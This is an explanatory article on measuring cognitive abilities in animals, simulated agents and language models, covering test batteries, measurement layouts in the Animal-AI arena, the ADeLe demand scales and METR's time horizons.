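Repeating a study with other animals would help. In a survey of 210 animal cognition researchers, about 90% agreed that replications are important, but 79% disagreed that the field does enough of them. The typical respondent expected to publish 80% of their studies, and some said they left studies unpublished because the results were negative or uninteresting. A failed replication can also be hard to interpret, because the new study usually differs from the original in some way that might explain the failure.

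Different studies may also use the same animals. *EVApeCognition*, a collection of data from 150 publications by one research centre in Leipzig, covers only 81 apes, and 78 of them took part in more than one study. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence about apes in general than it would be if each study had used different apes.

Researchers also cannot assume that an animal would get the same result again. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, found that only 13% of the papers it covered had tested whether individual results were repeatable.

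### Comparing animals with one another

Animal researchers also use population-level methods. They give many animals a set of tests, called a *test battery*, and look for correlations between their scores, as psychologists do with people. In *Comparative psychometrics*, Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) used this approach to ask whether tests of *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back an automatic response, measure a single ability.

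The A-not-B task tests whether an animal can hold back a habit. The animal repeatedly finds food under cup A, then watches someone put it under cup B. Reaching for A again suggests that it couldn't. In the cylinder task, the animal has to reach food through the end of a transparent tube instead of bumping into the side.

A large earlier study had found that species which did well on the A-not-B task tended to do well on the cylinder task. Völter and colleagues reanalysed its results for 192 animals from 15 species and found no such relationship among individuals. Animals that passed the A-not-B task did 18% worse on the cylinder task, a difference that could be due to chance. Each animal had only one A-not-B trial, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. Still, this is another case in which a correlation among groups did not appear among individuals. Völter and colleagues also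 compared four measures of inhibitory control in a smaller set of monkeys and found no clear pattern.

It is hard to establish what a single animal can do partly because each test requires several abilities. New Caledonian crows did much better on the A-not-B task after training in following a person's hand, so some of their earlier mistakes may have had little to do with inhibition. Adding a third cup that never contains food would help separate the causes. An animal that wrongly chooses A is probably repeating a habit, while one that chooses the third cup may just be distracted. The third cup would improve tests of a single animal as well as comparisons between animals.

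Test batteries can also give inconsistent results, as they do with language models. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found that spatial tasks formed one factor, while some social and physical tasks shared another. A second study, with 99 chimpanzees, found separate spatial, tool-related and social components. The studies used slightly different tasks and statistical methods, so their different results may not reflect a difference between the chimpanzees.

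Bohn, Eckert and colleagues took more measurements of each animal. They tested 43 great apes every two weeks, in two phases over about a year and a half. The apes had to follow a person's gaze, find food from the rattle of a full cup, find it from the silence of an empty one, choose the larger of two amounts, and wait for a bigger reward.

Four of the five tasks measured individual differences reliably, with roughly three quarters or more of the variation in scores coming from real differences between apes rather than measurement error. Across the tasks, more than 75% of the real differences were stable over time, and the rest came from passing changes such as an ape's mood or attention that day.

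The unreliable task was choosing between five and seven pieces of food. Only about half the variation in scores reflected real differences between apes. But the apes as a group did better than chance throughout the study, so the task was good evidence that apes can tell the two amounts apart, even though it was a poor way to rank them.

Averages also hid changes in individuals. When the cup was silent, the apes' average was close to chance for most of the first phase and rose in the second. It probably rose because a few apes, mostly from one group of chimpanzees, suddenly improved and stayed at the higher level.

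In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Bohn, Völter and colleagues tested 48 apes on six tasks and again found that stable individual characteristics best predicted performance. Results on the non-social tasks were correlated, but results on the social tasks were not, even with one another. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that the study was an invitation to consider ways of dividing up cognition "other than the ones that we put in place for humans".

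### Testing a language model like an animal

Researchers have already adapted many animal experiments for AI agents in a simulated arena called Animal-AI. Rane and colleagues argue that evaluators of language models should adopt five principles from animal research:

- Design control tests that could prove your explanation wrong.
- Vary the test materials.
- Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
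- Distinguish what the subject does from the mechanism behind it.
- Adapt the test to the subject, while noting the subject's limitations.

As a demonstration, the researchers tested transitive inference in GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now far behind the best systems. In their first experiment, the model was given a list of statements, each comparing two neighbouring items, and then answered questions about pairs. Some lists ranked animals from largest to smallest, some put them in the wrong order, and some used random strings of letters. The researchers also switched between "bigger than" and the symbol ">", which should not affect the answers of a system that has inferred the order.

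Their second experiment was closer to the animal studies. The researchers put seven words in a hidden order. The model saw two words at a time, chose one and learned whether it was right. It had ten trials with each of the six neighbouring pairs, then had to choose between words that hadn't appeared together before. The researchers repeated this ten times with different pairings of the words.

| Task | Correct answers |
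|---|---|
| Short lists, such as A or C? | 100% |
| Seven animals in order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words, with the order learned from feedback | 40% |

In the last task, the model did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so it showed no sign of transitive inference, even though it had learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials. In the first experiment, like monkeys and pigeons, it was more accurate on pairs that were farther apart.

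Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. Its success did depend heavily on how they presented the task, but its 92% score on random strings is good evidence that it could infer an order from written statements, since it couldn't have known anything about the strings beforehand. The lower score on the reversed animals may show that it had trouble setting aside what it knew about their sizes, rather than trouble with transitive inference.

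The 40% score is also hard to interpret because the last task changed several things at once. The model had to remember feedback from 60 trials, notice that the separate pairs formed a single order, and make the inference. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues mention a study of a similar task in which people who hadn't realised what it required did no better than chance on the important pairs, which doesn't show that those people were incapable of transitive inference.

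As a further control, researchers could give the model the same 60 trials and then tell it that the words have a fixed order. If its score rose well above 50%, it had probably failed to notice the order before. If the score stayed near 50%, the researchers could list all the correct answers from training and ask again, to see whether it had been failing to remember them.

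## How can task demands reveal one system's abilities without data from other systems?

An evaluator who knows what each task demands can often use a system's results alone to work out which ability it lacks. Animal researchers do this with control tests, comparing two or three conditions at a time. An AI system may take thousands of tasks that combine many demands, too many to compare by eye. Burden and colleagues therefore turned the same reasoning into a statistical model called the measurement layout.

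### Two explanations for one failure

Suppose an agent (an AI system that acts in an environment) has to reach a reward that has rolled behind a wall. It needs object permanence to know the reward is still there, and navigation to get to it. Before the test, we assume the agent has a 50% chance of having each ability, independently of the other. We assume it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has every ability the task demands and 0.1 if it doesn't, which allows for slips and lucky finds.

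The agent fails. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting probability of each combination of abilities by the chance of failing with that combination, then divide by the sum of these products, which is 0.7. The agent then passes a second task that needs only navigation, and we update the probabilities again.

| Abilities the agent has | At the start | Chance of failing the first task | After the failure | After passing the navigation task |
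|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| Navigation only | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.750 |
| Object permanence only | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.083 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.321 | 0.083 |

Adding the two rows with object permanence gives it a probability of 0.36 after the failure, down from 0.5. Navigation also falls to 0.36, because the failure doesn't show which ability was missing. After the agent passes the second task, navigation rises to 0.83 and object permanence drops to 0.17, even though nothing was hidden in that task. If the agent had failed the second task too, object permanence would have risen to 0.48, because poor navigation alone could explain both failures.

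This method, called *triangulation*, uses tasks with different mixes of demands to find out which ability is responsible for a result. The same probabilities also give the agent a 17% chance of passing another hidden-reward task and a 77% chance of passing another navigation task.

The calculation used no other agent's results, but a mistake about which abilities each task needs, or how those abilities combine, would have made the answer wrong.

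### How a measurement layout works

Real abilities and task demands come in degrees. A measurement layout is a network that connects the known demands of each task to the unknown *profile* of one system. The profile contains the system's capabilities, biases and noise level. A bias is a preference or limitation that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as a tendency to turn left. Noise accounts for results that nothing else in the layout explains.

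Each connection in the network has a *linking function*, a formula for how one quantity affects another. The most common one starts from the *margin*, which is the capability minus the demand, and passes it through a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{capability} - \text{demand})}}$$

This is Rasch's formula with the demand in place of the item's difficulty. Researchers have to estimate Rasch's difficulty from many systems' answers, but they can measure the distance to a reward before any system has taken the test. The capability also has the same unit as the demand. For example, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres has an even chance of reaching a reward 20 metres away, an 88% chance at 18 metres and a 12% chance at 22.

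A bias towards one side changes the margin. Suppose we code rewards on the right as 1 and rewards on the left as −1, multiply this by the agent's bias and add the result to the margin. If an agent's ability exactly matched the distance, a bias of 1 would lead it to reach 73% of the rewards on its right and 27% of those on its left.

When a task makes several demands, the evaluator has to decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If it can't, the demands are *non-compensatory*, and the layout multiplies the chances of meeting each one. For example, an agent that has to see a reward and walk to it, with a 0.2 chance of spotting it and a 0.9 chance of managing the walk, has a 0.18 chance of success. For *compensatory* demands, such as locating something by sight or by sound, the layout adds instead, as in factor analysis. When one ability depends on another,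 the formula for the dependent ability includes the result for the other.

The invented agent had four possible ability profiles, but a layout with continuous scales allows infinitely many. Burden and colleagues used PyMC, a program for Bayesian statistics, to draw 2,000 profiles for each agent. Profiles that explained the agent's results well were drawn more often. The average of the draws is the estimate for each ability, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. Prunty and colleagues have since applied layouts to language models.

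### The Animal-AI Olympics

The first real data came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest described in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020). Contestants built agents that moved around a simulated 3D arena and collected rewards. The contestants didn't see the 300 tasks beforehand, and the organisers had adapted almost all of them from research on animals.

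Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, had already studied how 68 of the agents did on 99 of the simplest tasks. They chose the relevant task features by thinking about the tasks instead of extracting factors from the agents' scores. They expected a reward to be harder to get if it was small, far away or behind the agent, and expected its colour to make no difference. Predictions of new results based only on each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time. Adding the reward's size, distance and position in front of or behind the agent cut this to 20.6%. However, the predictive model learned from all the agents' results together, so the method was not yet purely individual-level.

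Burden and colleagues fitted a separate layout to each of the same 68 agents, using 69 tasks. It had two capabilities, navigation and vision, along with a left-right bias and a noise level. The chance of managing the navigation was the logistic curve applied to

$$\text{navigation} - \text{distance} \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{behind}\right) + \text{bias} \times \text{side}$$

where "behind" is 0 for a reward in front, 0.5 for one at the side and 1 for one behind. A reward behind the agent therefore counts as one and a half times as far away. The chance of seeing the reward depended in the same way on visual ability minus the reward's smallness. The researchers multiplied the two chances and then mixed in the noise:

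$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - \text{noise}) \times P(\text{navigate}) \times P(\text{see}) + \text{noise} \times (1 - \text{average})$$

The last bracket is one minus the agent's overall success rate. It is small for a strong agent, so more noise means more unexpected failures. It is large for a weak agent, so more noise means more unexpected successes.

Three of the agents show what the layout added to the overall score. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations.

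| Agent | Tasks passed | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) | Noise (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 | 0.26 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.26 |

The first two agents have almost the same score, but cocel seems to see better and ocorcoll-AI seems to navigate better, so a developer would want to fix a different thing in each. For Juohmaru, we can use the average estimates to predict success on a new task. If a fairly large reward, with a smallness of 0.2, is straight ahead at a distance of 1.5, the formulas give a 48% chance of success. Moving the reward directly behind the agent lowers this to 40%.

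These profiles are rough, because each comes from only 69 pass-or-fail results. The differences between cocel and ocorcoll-AI are only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as their standard deviations, so they could be partly due to chance. Biases were even harder to estimate. Thursday, the agent with the strongest tendency to go right, had a bias of 1.14 ± 0.76.

The contest also shows one advantage of assessing each agent without data from the others. Eleven of the 68 agents passed 26% of the tasks and had nearly identical profiles, so they were probably close copies of one another. Such copies would distort an item response model or a factor analysis, but here they did not affect any other agent's profile.

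To check the profiles, Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, predicted each agent's results on them, and repeated this 15 times. They graded the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layouts gave better predictions than the agent's average success rate did.

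The researchers point out that there is little variation to explain outside that range. The published formulas may also be part of the cause. Visual ability stops at 1.9, so even an agent with perfect estimates has at most an 87% chance of seeing the largest reward and a 50% chance of seeing the smallest. No profile in this layout could reproduce the 99% pass rate of the best agents in the contest. Letting both abilities go well above the hardest demands would have removed this limit.

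### High scores without cooperation

A layout can also show that a test rewards something other than the ability it was meant to measure. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered agents that had to get along with unfamiliar agents in 51 scenarios. The organisers had noted which of 16 cooperation demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, each scenario involved.

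Tešić and colleagues used seven of these demands and a simpler formula. An entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the product of seven numbers, one per demand. Each number was the entry's ability to meet the demand if the demand was present, and otherwise a *base chance* that was the same for all absent demands. With a base chance of 0.95, an entry's expected score would be 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario with no cooperation demands. If a scenario demanded only reciprocity and the entry's ability there was 0.5, the expected score would fall to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37.

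Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances but were not consistently better at cooperating. Some lower-scoring entries were much better at following conventions and at reciprocity. The contest's organisers reported that the winner had hand-written a strategy for each environment. Tešić and colleagues think the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help, so a developer looking for cooperative agents should not simply pick the winner.

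For several entries, the layout predicted scores poorly, and so did standard machine-learning models that used the same demands. The listed demands evidently missed something important about those entries, and Tešić and colleagues left the entries out of the profiles. Three demands (time pressure, ostracism and choosing a partner) always occurred together in the scenarios, so no results could have separated their effects.

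Other systems' results still influenced these profiles indirectly. Tešić and colleagues fitted each entry's layout separately, but they kept only demands associated with lower scores across the top entries as a group. With different competitors, they might have kept different demands.

### Agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the true abilities of the agents in either contest, so good predictions were the only check on the profiles. Burden and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 30 synthetic agents whose abilities they had chosen. The researchers split into two teams. Team A wrote rules for each agent and generated its passes and failures from them. Team B saw only the results and the tasks, and had to describe the agents.

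Burden and colleagues used 2,188 task instances from O-PIAAGETS, an object-permanence battery for the Animal-AI arena presented in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022). In the first type of task, adapted from a test for apes, a reward drops behind one of three barriers and the agent must choose a ramp that it can't come back up. In the second, the reward falls into one of up to 12 holes. In the third, adapted from a study of day-old chicks, the reward starts to roll away and the lights go out. When they come back on, the reward is out of sight, and only one wall could be hiding it.

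Many tasks were controls that looked similar but kept the reward visible. Others tested only basic skills such as climbing ramps and avoiding lava. Researchers can usually assume that an ape can walk to food and wants it, but they can't assume this of an artificial agent.

Team B's layout had seven capabilities. Ramps, lava and platforms were either present or absent, so the layout represented the ability to handle each as a probability. For object permanence, the demand was the number of hiding places multiplied by the number of seconds the reward was out of sight, so a reward hidden for two seconds among three places had a demand of 6. This scale was a guess about what makes such tasks hard. Cognitive scientists usually treat object permanence as something an animal either has or lacks.

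The agents included some simple reference cases and three more interesting kinds.

| Kind of agent | Example of Team A's rule | Team B's description |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Passes every task | Perfect |
| One weakness ("Achilles heel") | Passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava | Has object permanence, trouble with lava |
| Depends on the context | Passes the navigation and cup tasks and fails the rest | Weak object permanence, trouble with platforms |
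| Imitator ("fraudster") | Goes to where it last saw the reward | High performance, has object permanence |

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly and did particularly well on those with a single weakness. For the agent with the lava problem, the team estimated its ability to handle lava at 0.08, close to the true value of 0.1.

Burden and colleagues also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake. The last column covers agents that Team A built using only features that Team B included in its layout.

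| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built from included features |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For comparison, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.5 if all the true values were 0 or 1, and 0.29 if they were evenly spread. The estimates for ramps are therefore poor. The error for object permanence, the ability the battery was designed to test, fell by more than half when the layout contained everything that affected the agents. The estimates for vision and memory didn't improve, so having the right features was not always enough.

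Some mistakes came from the structure of the layout. One agent had object permanence but a poor memory. Because the layout made success at object permanence depend on memory, Team B concluded that the agent was somewhat weak in both. Another agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green. Team B had left colour out of the layout and instead reported that the agent had a slight problem with lava.

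The study was a favourable test in some respects. Both teams knew the battery and the general abilities and biases it involved. No agent moved through the arena, and rules such as "pass 95% of tasks unless there is lava" have much the same form as the layout's formulas, whereas trained agents may fail in less regular ways.

### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

Team B's layouts also predicted results on held-out tasks. Their Brier scores were better than those of the agent's average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, the same for four and worse for five. For the agent with the lava problem, the layout scored 0.067 and the average 0.250 (lower is better). Most of the agents for which the layouts did worse passed nearly every task. The average also had an advantage because the held-out tasks had the same mix of difficulties as the other tasks. Burden and colleagues expect it to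 do much worse if the mix changes, but they didn't test this.

The most accurate layout, the one for Agent 23 (the context-dependent example in the table), described its agent wrongly. Its Brier score was 0.012, against 0.250 for the average. Team A had built Agent 23 to pass hidden-reward tasks only when they used cups. Team B's layout didn't include the type of task, but it did include platforms, and the cup tasks happened to be the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms. The layout could therefore predict almost every failure by attributing it to trouble with platforms and object permanence.

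The predictions would have failed if the cup tasks had included platforms. Agent 23 would still have passed, while an agent that couldn't handle platforms would have failed. Burden and colleagues consider Team B's description reasonable given the tasks it had, and no analysis of those results could have done much better without knowing the task types. Good predictions on held-out tasks support an explanation only if those tasks separate features that always occurred together in earlier tasks.

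### The imitators

Two of the synthetic agents had no object permanence and went to the last place where they had seen the reward. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the battery needs the tasks with a blackout. This rule works when a reward drops behind a barrier or into a hole, because the agent last saw it there, but it fails when the reward moves in the dark. An agent that always looks behind the largest wall can pass many of the chick tasks, but it will fail on cups of equal size.

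The battery therefore contained the right evidence, but Team B still missed both imitators. One imitator got the same estimate for object permanence as the perfect agent, with almost the same small uncertainty. Burden and colleagues recommend treating wide uncertainty as a sign that a layout lacks an important ability or bias, but the uncertainty here was small.

One problem was that the battery had 359 cup tasks that required object permanence but only 36 chick tasks, and the rule failed on only some of the chick tasks. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. But the more basic problem was that the layout didn't include the rule as a possible explanation.

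To see how much this matters, suppose the invented agent from the start of this section passes ten ordinary hidden-reward tasks and then fails one with a blackout. We can use two models to calculate the probability that it has object permanence. The second model also includes a 50% chance that the agent follows the last-seen rule, which works as well as object permanence on ordinary tasks but not after a blackout.

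| Results so far | Model without the rule | Model with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary tasks passed | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Ten passed, then one blackout task failed | Almost 100% | 18% |

Without the rule, object permanence is the only good explanation for ten successes, so the model treats the later failure as a slip. With the rule, ten successes fit both explanations, and a thousand more of the same kind wouldn't raise the probability above 67%. A single blackout task is very informative in this second model, even without extra weight, because the two explanations predict different results.

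Triangulation can therefore rule out only explanations that are in the model. More data of the same kind can't make up for a missing explanation, and may make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

Finding the missing explanations requires knowledge of the subject. In *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, Voudouris discusses a cat, described by the naturalist George Romanes, that could open a latched door. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or learned by trial and error. It might even have learned to respond to the door's colour, in which case repainting the door would be enough to stop it. An evaluator who hadn't considered colour would have no reason to run that test.

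### Building the rival explanation

Researchers can also include a rival explanation by building an agent that behaves as the explanation predicts and giving it the same tasks. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues did this with a program that approached any reward it could see, avoided lava and went around walls, but had no memory of things out of sight. They compared it with 30 children aged four to seven and with agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. One of the trained agents used the Dreamer-v3 algorithm and had practised on all the basic tasks and controls.

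| Subject | Holes, reward visible | Holes, reward hidden | Cups, reward visible | Cups, reward hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 71% | 69% | 47% | 61% |
| Program without memory | 58% | 4% | 42% | 11% |
| Dreamer-v3 agent | 70% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The researchers compared these success rates directly, without a measurement layout, but the logic is the same. On the tasks with holes, the Dreamer-v3 agent did as well as the children when the reward was visible, so it could evidently handle the arena. When the reward was hidden, its success rate fell sharply, closely matching the drop for the program without memory. This is good evidence that the agent lacked object permanence, at least on tasks of this kind, though it may have done better with visible rewards partly because it had practised on that version.

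The cup tasks provide almost no evidence about whether the same agent has object permanence. The agent failed nearly all of them even when it could see the reward, so something other than a lack of object permanence was enough to explain the failures.

The program without memory also passed 49% of the hidden-reward chick tasks, compared with 3% for agents moving at random. An evaluator who compared a new agent only with random movement could easily mistake a similar score for evidence of object permanence.

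## How are language models measured against fixed scales of difficulty?

In the Animal-AI arena, an evaluator can measure the distance to a reward before any agent has tried to reach it. Written questions have no such ready measurement, so someone has to decide what each question demands, and how much of it, without relying on which models got it right. Zhou and colleagues did this by writing descriptions of difficulty levels, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed how long people took.

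### Eighteen scales for written questions

Zhou and colleagues' method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They described it in a 2025 preprint and published the final paper in *Nature* in April 2026. It has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). Every level has a written description and three sample questions.

Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is (a model may have memorised a common one) and how long it takes, both of which make a question harder without requiring more ability. A separate score from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

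In the Sally-Anne test, for instance, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They treat two demands as separate if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other. Factor analysis might merge two such abilities if every tested model that was good at one was also good at the other.

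The levels are supposed to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. The researchers based this rule on how many people reach each stage of education, and have not yet calibrated it by testing people. The Sally-Anne example suggests that the rule is rough, because most school-age children pass that test.

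Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so rating every question on every scale by hand would have taken one person roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people per question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random choices would. By convention, anything above 0.7 is good. Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. Agreement among the people before their discussion averaged 0.83.

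The index penalizes small disagreements only slightly, though. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by one level would still score about 0.83. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o interprets the scales much as the researchers do, but many individual ratings could still be off by a level.

### From answers to an ability

If we sort questions on a scale of how much scientific knowledge they demand and calculate a model's percentage correct at each level, the results may not show how its success depends on that demand. A question that needs only a little science may need a lot of logic, so failing it would be weak evidence about the model's scientific knowledge.

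ADeLe deals with this by using a question for a given scale only if no other demand has a higher level. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Science demand | Logic demand | Reading demand | Used for the science curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 2 | No |

Requiring every other demand to be 0 would be cleaner, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such questions are hard to find and that this rule would exclude most of the collection.

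They then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the percentages at the different levels, called the *characteristic curve* of one model on one demand. Every level with at least 100 questions gets the same weight. They also add an imaginary point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and give it half of the total weight, so that the curve has to come down eventually.

The model's ability is the area under this curve. If the curve starts close to 100%, the area is almost the same as the level at which the model gets half the questions right. For a curve that crosses 50% at level m and has steepness k, the area is

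$$\text{ability} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1 + e^{km}\right)$$

With m = 4.3 and k = 1, this gives 4.31. An ability of 4.3 therefore means about even odds at that level.

For weak models, the area under the curve differs from the level at which the curve crosses 50%. If a curve starts at 62% and crosses 50% at level 1, with a steepness of 0.5, the area is 1.9. The model would get only about 38% of questions right at level 1.9. Using the area prevents negative ability scores, but it makes a weak model's score harder to interpret.

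Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions met the condition. The model got 62% of them right and had an ability of 4.3.

Now suppose an evaluator makes the test harder by including each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times. Almost the whole test then consists of level-5 questions, and the model's accuracy falls below 40%. But the model's success rate at each level and the weight of each level don't change, so the curve doesn't move and the ability is still 4.3.

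### What the profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%. Each model's 18 abilities make up its *capability profile*.

Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at mathematics and logic, as we would expect, but also at picking out relevant information and at tasks that require understanding other minds. Even a fairly small reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, showed these gains. In the Llama family, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on almost every scale.

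The scales can also explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. It took four tests of "reasoning":

| Benchmark | Score | What the questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning, typically levels 0 to 2 |
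| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | A lot of reasoning, around level 4 and sometimes 5 |

The model's reasoning is far above the level GSM8K requires and close to that of OlymMATH Hard. Zhou and colleagues argue that reducing its quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, but reducing it to 1 would lower the score a lot. The model's low score on GPQA is weaker evidence about its reasoning, since many GPQA questions also require specialised knowledge.

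Mixtures like this are common. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to have questions at a wide range of levels on the demands it claims to test and at low levels on the others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much text the model had to search through. The researchers chose the exact thresholds themselves, so a benchmark that narrowly missed one might still be useful.

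### Can the scales predict new results?

Scores that are already known are easy to explain, so the researchers also tried to predict results. For each of the 15 models, they trained a separate *random forest*, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on that model's results alone. The forest used a question's 18 demand levels and its guessing score to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

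They measured the quality of the predictions in two ways. AUROC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates, so lower is better.

| New to the program | AUROC | Calibration error |
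|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting success from a model's average score gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same chance of success. Zhou and colleagues also compared their forests with two stronger methods that used the text of the questions. One was a forest that used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to predict successes.

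On new questions from familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures about as well as the demand levels did, but its calibration error was 0.04. On new tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.79 and the word-based forest had 0.74. Both fell much further than the demand-based forests on new benchmarks. The demand levels therefore had a small advantage on new tasks and a larger one on new benchmarks, which are closer to the situation of someone who wants to use a model for a new job. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the demand-based forests took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned predictor needed around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

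These tests are more direct evidence for the demand levels than for the abilities. The forests' inputs did not include a model's 18 abilities. The forests learned their own rules for turning demands into predictions, and those rules could work well even if an ability estimate was wrong.

Some of the predictive power also has little to do with capability. Zhou and colleagues found that a forest could make fairly good predictions from just three features: how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess. Six of the 19 features gave most of the benefit. For GPT-4o, they gave an AUROC of 0.86 on new questions, compared with 0.88 for all 19. So we can't treat good overall predictions as evidence that all 18 scales measure what their names suggest.

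### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR uses a single scale, which is how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately, using the logarithm of human time as the demand. We can write the curve as

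$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and k is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which would be 30 minutes here.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for how long an AI system can work by itself. It adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

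The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do them as quickly as possible, then averages the times of the successful attempts. The professionals are new to the project, so METR recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer 2 hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

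ADeLe also includes human time, but only as one of the features that make questions harder without requiring more ability, as when a question bundles ten simple additions. METR tries to avoid such bundles by excluding tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Even so, when a 4-hour task is harder than a 1-hour task, the time doesn't show whether it requires better reasoning, more knowledge, or just more steps without a serious mistake.

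METR has had to keep adding longer tasks because models improve quickly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

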